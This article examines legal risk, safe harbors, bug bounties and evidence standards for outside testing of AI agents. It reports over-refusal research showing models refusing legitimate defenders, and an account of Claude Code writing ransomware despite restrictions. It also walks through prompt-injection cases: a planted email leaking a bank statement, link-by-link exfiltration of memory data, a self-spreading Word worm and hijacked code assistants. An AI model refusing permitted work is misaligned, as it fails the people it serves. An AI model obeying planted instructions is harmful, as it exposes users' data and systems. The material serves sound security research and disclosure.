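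In the 2024 round, the advocacy group Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics, including several of Longpre's co-authors, supported an exemption for research on the trustworthiness of AI systems. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) reports that the Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner endorsed the idea. The Register recommended refusing the exemption "as unnecessary", and the Librarian adopted her recommendations in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

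The reason for the refusal is good news for testers. The Register concluded that the research the petitioners described probably doesn't violate section 1201 in the first place. U.S. Copyright Office staff looked at three kinds of supposed lock:

- **Accounts.** A login is a real lock, and breaking into an authentication system could violate the law. But a researcher who opens a new account after a ban is using valid credentials. Most district courts have held that this isn't circumvention, even when the person had no permission to use the credentials.
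- **Rate limits.** These restrict how fast a customer can send requests. A program that waits longer after each error is complying with the limit, and OpenAI's own documentation explains how to write one. Switching between internet addresses didn't appear to be circumvention either.
- **Filters and safety training.** An almost infinite variety of prompts gets through these safeguards in normal use, so they don't control access in the way a password does. The system also processes a jailbreak prompt in the same way as any other prompt.

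The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which the Register has to consult, agreed on the first two. It disagreed about jailbreaks that get a model to reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions that the vendor places before the user's text. NTIA thought these jailbreaks do circumvent a lock, and it supported an exemption. The Register replied that NTIA had only vague statements about researchers being deterred and no specific example of research abandoned because of section 1201.

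She also argued against granting an exemption just to be safe, because it might imply that similar research outside the exemption was illegal when it probably wasn't. If a vendor did have a valid claim, she thought all four factors courts use to assess fair use would favor the researchers. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office told IPWatchdog (*Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024) that the refusal was not a judgment on the policy behind the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201".

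A court could read the statute differently, as NTIA did. The petitioners also mostly gave examples of chatbots returning text, and the Register doubted that users of such a service ever reach the copyrighted programs behind it. That doubt is less convincing for an agent like Devin, because someone who takes over its machine may be able to open the vendor's files.

An older exemption for security research, which the Librarian renewed in 2024, applies to devices that the researcher lawfully acquired and to systems whose owner or operator has authorized the work. It could help someone who takes apart the copy of Claude Code on her own laptop, but not someone who attacks a cloud-hosted agent without the vendor's permission. Exemptions last three years, so supporters of an AI exemption can request it again in the round that ends in 2027.

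### Other people's systems

Permission from the agent's vendor wouldn't cover other parties' systems that the agent uses, such as those of email providers and online stores. OpenAI states that third-party services have their own terms and that it isn't responsible for them. Anthropic forbids customers to use its products to gain unauthorized access to any system, so a test attack that reaches someone else's server without authorization could also breach the tester's contract with Anthropic.

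The tester doesn't control every step the agent takes, so such accidents can happen, as the AI Security Institute's tests in July 2026 showed.

The tester can also endanger other users by putting the attack text where their agents can read it. If she plants an instruction on a public web page or in a public bug report, a stranger's agent may carry it out. The instruction should therefore be harmless to anyone else or be placed where only her own agent will read it.

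A vendor can reduce a researcher's legal risk from third parties. GitHub, a code-hosting company, does this by getting any other affected company to commit not to sue the researcher before sharing details of a bug report with it. GitHub shares the researcher's identity only with written permission. It can offer this protection because it acts as the intermediary, but it can't bind companies it never contacts.

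### The argument for a safe harbor

Longpre and colleagues propose that vendors give testers permission in advance, through a safe harbor. They argue that outside testers find problems that companies miss. They cite jailbreaks that translate a request into a language with little training data, and ways to remove a model's safeguards through the vendor's own customization service. They also argue that a company's safety team is too small to represent all its users.

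Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace the argument against relying on secrecy in computer security to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military communication system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. They concede that secrecy can slow an attacker down. But hiding a flaw doesn't remove it, and publishing it helps other designers avoid the same mistake. Security researchers now usually report a flaw privately to the vendor before publishing it, so that the vendor has time to fix it.

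The next premise is that contracts and bans discourage this work, and the evidence for it is mixed. Longpre and colleagues rely partly on informal discussions among themselves and their peers, who report delaying research, choosing milder attacks, or sharing results only with friends. They acknowledge that this sample leaves out people who never started. The Copyright Office pointed to many published studies of closed AI systems that met no apparent obstacle. Klyman and colleagues respond that much of this research comes from groups with direct connections to the companies, while thousands of less connected researchers may be unwilling to take the risk. The documented suspensions support the claim about bans reasonably well, but there is much less evidence that the threat of a lawsuit has stopped anyone from testing AI.

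The authors then argue that vendors' own access programs can't replace independent testing, because the vendor chooses who gets in and may favor people it knows or never answer an application. If all this is right, researchers need protection that doesn't depend on the vendor choosing them.

They ask vendors for two promises, a legal safe harbor and a technical one. Under the legal safe harbor, a vendor would not sue over good-faith research, would treat it as authorized under the CFAA, would bring no claim under section 1201 of the DMCA, and would waive any terms that forbid the research. Under the technical safe harbor, which covers accounts, the vendor would make reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers, offer a transparent appeal, and restore accounts it had suspended by mistake.

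In return, researchers would stay within the agreed scope, avoid disrupting the service, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Anyone who came across another person's data would have to stop, report it and delete any copies. The authors insist that the vendor should not have the final say on who acted in good faith. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic both reserved that decision to their own "sole discretion", so a promise not to sue gives little protection to a researcher whose findings embarrass the company.

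### Attackers who claim to be researchers

Criminals would claim to be doing research, but the paper answers this objection well for the legal promise. The promise protects only people who followed the rules, and a court can check afterward whether they did. The vendor could still sue a thief who used an agent to steal a stranger's bank statements, even if he called himself a researcher.

The objection is harder to answer for accounts, because a vendor has to decide whether to block suspicious activity while it is happening, and a researcher's prompt injection may then look identical to a criminal's. Longpre and colleagues accept that telling the two apart is the main difficulty and offer two ways around it.

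One option is to have universities or nonprofits vet researchers in advance. Each organization would get its own API keys and take responsibility for any misuse. This saves the vendor from judging each person, but it does little for someone like Rehberger, who publishes on his own blog, unless an organization agrees to vouch for him. The authors also note that a vendor could undermine the arrangement by accepting only a few partners.

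The other option is to let the vendor suspend first and review the case later, ideally with outside reviewers. This is much easier for the vendor, which can keep blocking suspicious accounts immediately. The researcher loses some time but gets her account back. Prompt-injection tests should be among the easier cases to review, since a tester can show that she owned both the account that sent the attack and the one that received it.

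Klyman and colleagues argue that foreign adversaries will look for the flaws anyway, in response to a related worry that more testing would create danger. They also report that some companies support a safe harbor, that many companies' lawyers are wary of offering one voluntarily, and that several companies said they would not change their policies until the government made them.

### What vendors have adopted

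After seeing an early draft of the 2024 paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the authors found the scope ambiguous. In a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they noted that the AI developer Cohere allowed adversarial attacks on its API if researchers disclosed flaws properly, but made no explicit legal promise. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal. A year later, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection.

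In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounty programs for other companies, introduced a standard safe harbor for AI research. A company that adopts it promises to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, not to sue, to grant limited exemptions from its terms, and to support the researcher if a third party makes a claim. The safe harbor applies only to AI systems the company owns or controls.

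HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guide also rejects the "sole discretion" approach. Under the guide, a company and a researcher who disagree about good faith should look to common practice in security research, and the company can't withdraw protection retroactively. This covers most of the legal half of Longpre's proposal but little of the technical half, since HackerOne's commitments don't include keeping accounts open or restoring them. However, an exemption from the terms removes one reason for suspending an account.

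Companies have to opt in to HackerOne's AI safe harbor, whereas its older safe harbor for ordinary security research is on by default in new programs. Adopting the AI safe harbor doesn't add products to a program's scope. HackerOne's announcement names Anthropic as a customer but doesn't name any company that has adopted the new terms. A researcher should therefore check the vendor's program page for the safe harbor badge and confirm that the agent she wants to attack is in scope.

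The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to including both halves. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. Evaluators must meet conditions, such as respecting users' confidential data and following the company's disclosure procedure. But the code is voluntary, and this part concerns evaluators who study severe risks from the most capable models, so it may not protect a customer who attacks an email agent through an ordinary subscription.

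### A planted instruction in a test mailbox

Suppose a researcher in the United States wants to know whether ChatGPT's agent will obey instructions in a stranger's email. She opens two email accounts, connects one to the agent, and fills it with invented messages, including a fake bank statement. She then emails that account from the other one, hiding an instruction in the message to forward the statement to the sender. Finally, she asks the agent to deal with her new mail.

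| Layer | The test as described | A change that would increase the risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contract with OpenAI | Probably a breach if the attack gets past a safeguard | Using a script to repeat the test and collect the output |
| ChatGPT account | OpenAI may suspend it | Using the account she depends on for other work |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Low risk: she has the right to use every account | Getting into someone else's mailbox |
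| Section 1201 | Probably not a violation, by the Register's reasoning | Extracting the agent's system prompt, which NTIA considers circumvention |
| Third parties | The email provider's terms apply | Putting the instruction on a public page that strangers' agents might read |

The main legal uncertainty is whether a court would treat OpenAI's contractual ban as a limit on the researcher's access under the CFAA. If it did, she would still have a strong case that she acted in good faith, since the only private data at risk was made up. A lawsuit is much less likely than a suspension, which OpenAI can impose on its own.

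She can reduce that risk by first checking whether OpenAI's bounty program or safe harbor covers her planned test. A separate account would keep the test apart from her other work, although a vendor that bans her credit card or email address could still shut her out of both accounts. She should also record which accounts she owned and what she sent, because she would need this for an appeal.

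## Vendor programs that admit outside researchers

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and GitHub have paid outsiders for reports of flaws in their agents. OpenAI and Anthropic also give selected people free or less restricted access to their models. These programs limit which findings qualify, and several restrict what researchers may publish.

### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

OpenAI used to exclude model behavior from its bug bounty program, writing in an earlier version of the rules that "Model safety issues do not fit well within a bug bounty program". In March 2026, it opened a second program for abuse and safety risks that don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). Staff can move a report between the two programs.

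OpenAI's new bounty program lists prompt injection first. An attack qualifies if the attacker's text reliably hijacks a victim's agent, such as ChatGPT Agent, and gets it to do something harmful or leak the user's sensitive information. The researcher must be able to reproduce the behavior at least 50% of the time. The program also covers agents that take forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale, leaks of proprietary information about the models' reasoning, and ways of evading account suspensions.

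Every victim account must be a test account the researcher owns, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. The two-mailbox test meets that condition. The flaw must also have clear steps for fixing or reducing it, and this requirement is harder to meet. A flaw in the harness often has an obvious fix, such as removing a permission. But if the model follows instructions in a stranger's email because the text resembles a user's request, the only remedy may be more training, and OpenAI won't pay for suggestions of "general product improvements". OpenAI lists hijacking as in scope, so it presumably applies the second requirement loosely in those cases.

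OpenAI won't pay for general jailbreaks, such as getting ChatGPT to use rude language or repeat information that is easy to find with a search engine. It runs private campaigns on a few kinds of harm, such as help with biological weapons, and researchers have to apply to join.

### An attack that works one time in ten

Suppose a planted email gets an agent to forward a bank statement one time in ten. This is well below OpenAI's 50% threshold, but an attacker who sent the email to 1,000 users would get about 100 statements. Email costs almost nothing to send, so he could also keep trying the same user. If the attempts are independent, seven emails give him a 52% chance of at least one success, and 22 give him a 90% chance. His real chances may be lower, because the user or the vendor's monitors might notice the repeated emails.

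The threshold does save work for the staff who check reports. If an attack works half the time, they have a 97% chance of seeing it succeed at least once in five tries. If it works one time in ten, they need 29 tries for a 95% chance. A vendor that receives many mistaken reports has a reason not to test each one 29 times.

A good attack can also fail to qualify through bad luck. An attack with a true success rate of 60% has a 17% chance of succeeding four times or fewer in ten attempts. With 50 attempts, the chance that it succeeds less than half the time drops to about 6%, but the researcher has to pay for the extra 40 attempts.

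OpenAI's announcement doesn't define an attempt. A researcher could argue that a series of seven emails is a single attack, which would then work 52% of the time. OpenAI might disagree, but this is a more realistic description of what an attacker would do.

### What Anthropic, GitHub and Google pay for

Anthropic's main bounty program covers flaws in its infrastructure and code. Its May 2026 rules exclude jailbreaks and other problems with model outputs, and list a separate email address for reporting them. Prompt injection doesn't clearly belong in either category, because the attack works on the model but does its damage through the tools the model uses.

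In March 2026, Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Claude's memory feature to Anthropic. According to Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)*, Anthropic closed the report as a safety issue and encouraged him to send it to another address. He did, never got a response, and published the attack.

Anthropic's rules contain other exclusions that matter for agents. Claude Code has a mode that accepts the agent's file edits automatically, and other software on the machine may then run the edited files. Anthropic considers this the responsibility of the user who turned the mode on. It also treats flaws in beta features as "non-core" for the first month after release, so people who test a new agent immediately presumably earn lower rewards.

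Testers must open their accounts with a HackerOne email address and add their HackerOne username to the requests they send. This helps Anthropic tell researchers from criminals, which should reduce the risk of a mistaken suspension. Anthropic could also use this information to handle testers' traffic differently from ordinary customers' traffic. There's no evidence that it does, but if it did, test results might not show how the product treats customers.

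Vendors can pay very little for reports of agent hijacking. In October 2025 the researcher Aonan Guan reported to Anthropic that he could hijack one of its agents. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that Anthropic asked whether the technique could also steal more sensitive data, such as GitHub access tokens. It could, and Anthropic raised the severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4, which is in the critical range, and paid him $100.

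That matches the $100 that Anthropic's current rules offer, at its discretion, for reports that lead it to update its documentation. Anthropic added to its security documentation after Guan's report. The amount seems to reflect the kind of fix Anthropic chose, since a 9.4 rating would normally suggest a much larger reward.

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, first dismissed a related finding about its Copilot agent as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce, then paid $500 for it in March 2026. Google paid an undisclosed amount for a flaw in its Gemini agent. None of the three companies published an advisory or requested an entry in the public catalog of software flaws, so customers had no easy way to learn that they were running an affected version.

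GitHub introduced a VIP program that pays much more to researchers with a record: $1,000 for a low-severity flaw, $7,500 for medium, $20,000 for high and at least $30,000 for critical (GitHub, 2026). To qualify, a researcher needs one critical, two high, four medium or seven low-severity findings. Researchers therefore do their first work for GitHub at the ordinary rates, and GitHub decides how severe those findings are.

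### Private campaigns and free access

The largest advertised rewards are for jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to break its rules across a wide range of prompts. Participants try to get past Anthropic's filters and obtain detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions, which Anthropic shares only with accepted participants.

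Anthropic gives participants in its program free use of a copy of its latest model with the current filters. This removes the cost per attempt, which can be the largest expense in a long test. But participants may use the copy only for authorized attacks, and they must sign a nondisclosure agreement. Without Anthropic's permission, they can reveal little more than that the program exists and that they are in it. They may not describe a jailbreak even after Anthropic has fixed it.

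In a similar campaign, OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer all ten of the program's questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. Its successor takes applications on a rolling basis. OpenAI asks for the applicant's name, affiliation and experience, and requires a nondisclosure agreement.

| Program | Payment | Admission | What it leaves out |
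| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | First two rewards averaged $500 | Public program | Hijacks that work less than half the time; general jailbreaks |
| Anthropic's main bug bounty | $100 for a report that leads to a documentation change; more for other flaws | Public rules; testers need a HackerOne account | Jailbreaks and other model behavior |
| GitHub VIP program | $1,000 to at least $30,000 | A record of accepted findings | Newcomers |
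| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Up to $35,000 | Application and nondisclosure agreement | Anything except universal jailbreaks |
| OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty | Up to $25,000 in 2025 | Application and nondisclosure agreement | Anything outside biology |

The private campaigns are little use to someone testing whether an agent obeys planted emails, because that attack isn't a universal jailbreak.

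Research credits pay for use of a vendor's API, so they don't cover tests of the finished product. A researcher could use a $1,000 credit to develop an attack over 500 attempts at $2 each before trying it on the product.

### Whether a bounty pays for the work

A researcher deciding whether to look for a flaw can estimate her return as:

*expected profit = (chance of finding a flaw × chance that the vendor accepts it × reward) − cost*

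Suppose she buys a $20 subscription and makes 100 attempts at $2 each, for a total of $220. She also spends 20 hours, which adds $2,000 at $100 an hour. She has a 30% chance of finding something and, if she does, a 50% chance that the vendor will pay. These probabilities are invented. The second reward in the table is the three-month average payout from OpenAI's older security bounty when DIGIT checked it in spring 2026.

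| Reward | Expected payment | Profit if her time is free | Profit if her time costs $2,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 (Anthropic, documentation change) | $15 | −$205 | −$2,205 |
| $590.95 (OpenAI security bounty, average) | $89 | −$131 | −$2,131 |
| $7,500 (GitHub VIP, medium severity) | $1,125 | $905 | −$1,095 |
| $20,000 (GitHub VIP, high severity) | $3,000 | $2,780 | $780 |

To break even, she needs a reward of about $1,470 if she doesn't count the value of her time and $14,800 if she does. An expert like Rehberger would do better because he has a higher chance of finding a flaw and needs fewer hours. But even with the $20,000 reward, she would lose $720 on average if the chance of acceptance fell from 50% to 25%, and she has little control over that chance.

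Ayush Paul's report on Claude shows why. Willison (2026) explains that Claude's chat product remembers facts about the user and can fetch web pages, which makes it possible to steal data through a web address. An attacker's page tells Claude to add the user's private details to the end of an address and open it, and the attacker reads them in his server's log. Anthropic had blocked this by allowing Claude to open only addresses that the user had typed or its search tool had returned.

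Paul found that Claude could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. He built a website with a link for each letter of the alphabet, each leading to a page with further links. He included instructions saying that Claude had to find the user's profile by going through the pages letter by letter. Paul could see from his server which link Claude opened, and so learned the next letter each time. He extracted the user's name, home city and employer this way. The site showed the instructions only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, which made the attack harder for anyone else to spot.

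Anthropic didn't pay a bounty, saying it had already found the flaw internally. It has since stopped Claude from following links on fetched pages.

Anthropic may well have already known about the flaw Paul found. Its own staff look for the same flaws as outsiders, and a company shouldn't have to pay for information it already has. But Paul couldn't check, and he couldn't have known before he started that the work would earn nothing. In its May 2026 rules, Anthropic does warn researchers that it is already working to address ways of bypassing Claude Code's permission prompts and will probably close new reports about them as duplicates. The rules contain no such warning about the tool Paul attacked.

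A vendor that rejects reports of flaws it has already found could make these refusals easier to trust by publishing a dated cryptographic fingerprint of each internal finding. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the flaw, but the vendor could later show the rejected researcher the record used to create it.

Duplicate reports are likely to become more common. The hacker Luke Stephens argues, as summarized in the newsletter tl;dr sec, that anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model can now find critical bugs that used to take years of experience to find. As a result, he says, more people are reporting flaws and payouts are down. He also says that top bounty hunters now spend hundreds to thousands of dollars a month on AI models. If he's right, researchers are spending more for smaller rewards and a lower chance of acceptance, although a better chance of finding a flaw offsets some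 of this.

Bounties also pay only for successful attacks. A researcher whose 300 careful attempts all fail has learned something useful about the product, but no program in the table would pay her for it. Anthropic's rules prohibit disrupting its systems with tools that generate "substantial amounts of traffic", so someone planning thousands of automated attempts would need to clear them with the company first. Bounties therefore fund very little measurement of attack success rates, the most expensive part of testing.

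### Vetted access for security professionals

Security researchers increasingly use AI models in their work, and the models sometimes refuse to help. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied how often models refuse people who are defending computer systems. It used 2,390 real exchanges from a competition in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers, and all the requests came from defenders.

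*AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the models refused outright in 12.2% of cases. The rate was 43.8% for making a system harder to attack, 34.3% for analyzing malware, and zero for reading logs. Refusals were 2.72 times as likely when the request contained words such as "exploit" or "payload". The pattern held even when students explained that they were defenders.

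The students were telling the truth, but a criminal could type the same explanation. A model that sees only the text of a request can't check who sent it, so there is a good case for verifying the person instead. The security group Cisco Talos calls the effect of these refusals a "safety penalty" and advises organizations to measure how often their models refuse. Cisco has a commercial interest in this complaint because it has its own security models, but the student data supports the complaint.

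Anthropic and OpenAI both now verify people and then relax the restrictions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes the three tiers that Anthropic introduced in October 2026:

- **Defense Access** is for analyzing malware, investigating incidents and confirming vulnerabilities. Individual researchers can apply if they have a record of reporting flaws, and Anthropic aims to answer within days.
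- **Red Team Access** adds simulated attacks on systems that the participant has permission to test. Only organizations can apply, and the review may take weeks.
- **Specialized Access** is for a small group of organizations that test systems such as power grids and flight controls. Anthropic reviews these applicants together with the US government.

The checks become stricter with each tier. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, Defense Access requires proof of identity and a paid subscription. Red Team Access requires company verification, phishing-resistant login, controlled credentials, and a Team or Enterprise plan. OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has tiers called Blue and Red. OpenAI approves some individuals, who must complete verification and meet account security requirements.

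Anthropic's tiers differ widely in how much hacking activity they block. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated hacking operations, five times each, under the settings for different tiers. Without vetted access, its safeguards blocked all 50 runs at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 runs, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

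An independent researcher can therefore get the tier in which four of 50 runs succeeded, but not the one in which 34 did. This difference matters less for prompt injection than for the multistage break-ins in the benchmark, because a planted email may be a few sentences of ordinary English that the researcher can write herself. She is more likely to need the model's help after hijacking an agent, to show how much of the machine an attacker could control.

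Vetting can also be less thorough than it sounds. Graham Helton, a security researcher whose requests Claude Code had refused, applied to an earlier version of Anthropic's program. Helton writes in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* that Anthropic approved him within a few days and warned him that he still wouldn't be able to write ransomware, but Claude Code then wrote some for him. Anthropic says that under the October rules it still blocks ransomware deployment in real time at the Red Team level.

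Participants with vetted access may test only systems they are authorized to assess. The access doesn't give them permission to attack Claude, so researchers who want to attack Anthropic's own agents still have to rely on the bounty rules.

### Public competitions

A public competition lets people attack agents without applying to the vendor or having a record of earlier findings. In 2025 the AI security company Gray Swan ran one with the UK's AI Security Institute. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that participants attacked 22 AI agents in 44 scenarios modeled on real uses. They submitted 1.8 million prompt injections, and more than 60,000 got an agent to break its rules, for example by revealing private data or carrying out a forbidden financial transaction.

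That is a success rate of about 3.3%, but it combines experts with beginners and strong attacks with casual attempts. Zou and colleagues then tried the most effective attacks on 19 models. Nearly all the models broke their rules for most of the targeted behaviors within 10 to 100 attempts. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, and larger or more capable models weren't consistently harder to attack.

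These results suggest that OpenAI's 50% threshold is too strict as a measure of danger, because an attacker who can make 100 attempts doesn't need an attack that works half the time. They are weaker evidence about any particular product, because the organizers built the scenarios and connected the models to tools themselves. Participants weren't attacking ChatGPT Agent or Claude Code with the vendor's own harness and filters in place.

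In a competition, the organizers choose the targets and set the prizes in advance, so participants know what a successful attack is worth and don't have to persuade a vendor that it exposes a security flaw. But they can test only the agents and goals that the organizers picked.

### The vendor as gatekeeper

Lawrence Chan told Axios that evaluators of unreleased models have to stay on the companies' "good side". An independent researcher with a subscription has more freedom until she enters a vendor's program. The vendor then decides whether her finding is in scope, how severe it is and whether someone else found it first. Anthropic's bounty rules still let the company judge whether she acted in good faith.

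Researchers who depend on these decisions may avoid embarrassing the company, and the public may hear mostly about flaws the company doesn't mind discussing. None of the cases above proves that a vendor rejected a report because it was embarrassing. Anthropic could have refused to pay Paul because the report really was a duplicate, and could have failed to answer Rehberger because its staff were overworked. But an outsider can't tell, because the vendor holds all the records.

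Vendors have good reasons to screen people for some kinds of access. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 34 of 50 simulated hacking operations once Anthropic relaxed its safeguards, and a criminal with that access could do real harm. Publishing the questions from the biology campaigns might also be dangerous. Vendors also need a way to handle bad reports. Anthropic's rules allow it to close AI-written reports that are false or purely theoretical, and GitHub says it wants to reward the quality of submissions rather than the number.

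These reasons don't apply to a customer who plants an email in her own mailbox. She is using the same product as everyone else, with all the safeguards on, and only her own data is at risk. OpenAI runs a public program for this kind of attack, which suggests that it sees little need to select the testers.

The case for screening also doesn't explain the restrictions on publishing, since a vendor could check who takes part and still let them describe a flaw once it is fixed. In its main bounty program, Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to disclose their findings, but it asks them to wait for its written confirmation. The rules set no deadline for that confirmation, although they also refer researchers to HackerOne's disclosure guidelines.

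A researcher whose report goes unanswered has to choose between publishing and waiting. Anthropic promises not to sue people who follow its policy, so she could lose that protection if she publishes without confirmation. If she waits, other users remain exposed to a flaw they don't know about.

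## What a working attack proves

If a vendor says that a stranger's email can't get its agent to leak a bank statement, one such leak proves the vendor wrong. A researcher with two test mailboxes can demonstrate the leak on her own. She doesn't need the vendor's code, logs or consent, because the claim is about what the product does, and she can see that in her own mailbox.

A tester's result holds for the version she attacked, with the settings she used. It contradicts the claim "this cannot happen" but not "fewer than 1% of attacks succeed", which allows for some successes. Cat Wu's remark that Anthropic had "pretty much mitigated every attack" is somewhere between the two, so it is hard to refute with a single case.

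She also has to show that the planted instruction caused the leak, because agents sometimes do damage with no attacker involved, as when one at Anthropic deleted branches of a code repository. She should therefore repeat the task with the instruction removed from the email. If the agent forwards the statement in eight of ten runs with the instruction and in none of ten without it, the instruction is almost certainly the cause.

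An agent's account of its own actions is poor evidence. Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, tricked Microsoft's Outlook Copilot into reporting that an organization was under cyberattack, according to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*. An agent that can report an invented attack can also claim to have sent a file it never sent. The researcher's proof is the statement's arrival in her second mailbox.

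### What it leaves open

A single success is very weak evidence of how often an attack works. An attack that works one time in twenty can still succeed on the first try, and a video of that try would look just like a video of an attack that always works. Even with eight successes in ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 44% to 97%.

The effort needed to find an attack matters too. Suppose a researcher tries 200 wordings and one of them works nearly every time. The 199 failures show how hard the attack was to find, but a criminal who copies the working wording doesn't have to repeat them, so the high success rate describes the danger once the wording is known. A report that gives only one of these numbers will make the product look either much weaker or much stronger than it is.

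The number of people at risk is even harder to estimate from outside. Måløy also found that a hidden instruction in a Word document could get Microsoft's Copilot to falsify a report and copy the instruction into it. Copilot has 30 million paid seats (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure*), but the attack reaches a user only when Copilot draws on an infected document that the user chose as a source or that Copilot found in the user's online storage. Måløy can't estimate how often that happens, though Microsoft may be able to.

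A demonstration also doesn't show that criminals use the attack. The researcher RyotaK found a way to compromise the software that connects Claude to code repositories on GitHub, but demonstrated it only in his own test repositories. The Hacker News (2026) found no public sign that anyone had used this route against a real target, although attackers had exploited related ones. It also describes an automated attacker, HackerBot-Claw, that tried in February to inject instructions into a Claude-based code reviewer. Claude detected the attempt and did not follow the instructions. Attackers are evidently trying prompt injection, but a customer can't infer from this whether anyone is using the particular flaw a researcher reported.

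An outsider can learn something about whether the model or the harness is at fault by changing one part at a time. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, did something close to this with an attack that runs code on a developer's machine when the developer asks an agent to check someone else's software for flaws. Its *Exploit Brief* reports that the attack works in Claude Code with three Claude models and in OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, so a quirk of one model is unlikely to explain it. But different models can share a weakness, and so can different harnesses, so the result doesn't show which part the vendors should repair.

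### What others need in order to check it

A reader who wants to repeat an attack, or judge it without repeating it, needs roughly the following.

| What to report | Why it matters |
| --- | --- |
| Product, version and date | The vendor may have changed the product since |
| Model, permission mode and other settings | The same attack can work in one mode and fail in another |
| All attempts, including failed and discarded runs | Readers can estimate the success rate and the effort |
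| Runs without the planted instruction | They show whether the attack caused the effect |
| Logs of what the agent read and did | They help locate the step that went wrong |
| Proof of the effect from outside the agent | The agent's own statements may be false |

The version matters especially when the vendor fixes a flaw without saying so. Aonan Guan, the researcher Anthropic paid $100 for an earlier finding, discovered a way around Claude Code's limits on network connections. The flaw existed from October 2025 until the end of March 2026, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Silently Fixed Claude Code Null-Byte Sandbox Escape*. Someone who tried the attack in April on an updated copy would have failed and, without the version number, might have concluded that Guan was wrong.

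A second tester can use the reported number of attempts to decide how long to keep trying. If a report gives a success rate of 80% and five attempts all fail, something has changed or the report is mistaken, because that would happen by chance only about once in 3,000 times. If the reported rate is 10%, five failures are the most likely outcome, so they are almost no evidence of a change or a mistake.

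A complete report can also help criminals. Måløy described how his attack on Word works but withheld the exact wording, so readers can't repeat it. They can instead rely on Microsoft's confirmation of the behavior on March 31, 25 days after he reported it, as described in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* (Joos, 2026). That is good evidence, since Microsoft had no reason to admit to a flaw that didn't exist. A researcher whose vendor stops replying, as Cognition did with Johann Rehberger, has no such confirmation, but could share the full attack with another researcher in confidence and publish both sets of results.

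### Two tests of proprietary agents

In a penetration test, specialists attack a system with its owner's permission. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports two such tests of proprietary AI agents, which testers at IBM Research carried out in 2025. The testers wanted to know whether companies with strict code review avoid the flaws common in open-source agents, and in both cases they found such flaws.

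One product was an assistant that reads bug reports on GitHub and proposes repairs. The owners gave the testers its code and a diagram of its infrastructure, and ran a separate copy for them to attack. The testers found that anyone allowed to file a bug report could corrupt the proposed repairs by putting instructions for the assistant in the report. The attacker had to wait for a developer to ask the assistant to look at the report, but could hide the instructions from that developer. Such a report could also make the assistant's server run the attacker's commands, and copies of other customers' repositories were accessible from that server.

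Eykholt and colleagues say that having the code only made their work faster, and that a determined attacker could have learned much the same by watching the assistant's responses. This is plausible, because the assistant gave detailed explanations even when an attack failed, and an attacker could practice on their own repository. But the researchers made this judgment after seeing the code, and they didn't have a second team try without it.

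The other product let customers build and publish their own chatbots. A customer could run commands on the company's servers, where the testers found certificates, internal addresses and data left behind by earlier sessions. One route to the servers ran the customer's code without passing it through the language model, so the flaw there was in the harness, and training a safer model would not have helped.

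The most useful part of the paper may be what the developers said afterward. An outside attacker can show that safeguards failed, but is unlikely to learn why the developers had trusted them. The GitHub assistant's team held that a user who asks it to review a bug report is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". They had also relied on a filter that compared commands with fixed lists, and on cloud monitoring built for ordinary software. The monitoring raised no alarm because the malicious commands came from a trusted internal service.

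Eykholt and colleagues don't name the products, their versions or their owners, or say how many attempts they made, so nobody else can repeat the tests or tell whether IBM was testing its own software. Two products are also too few to show how common these flaws are.

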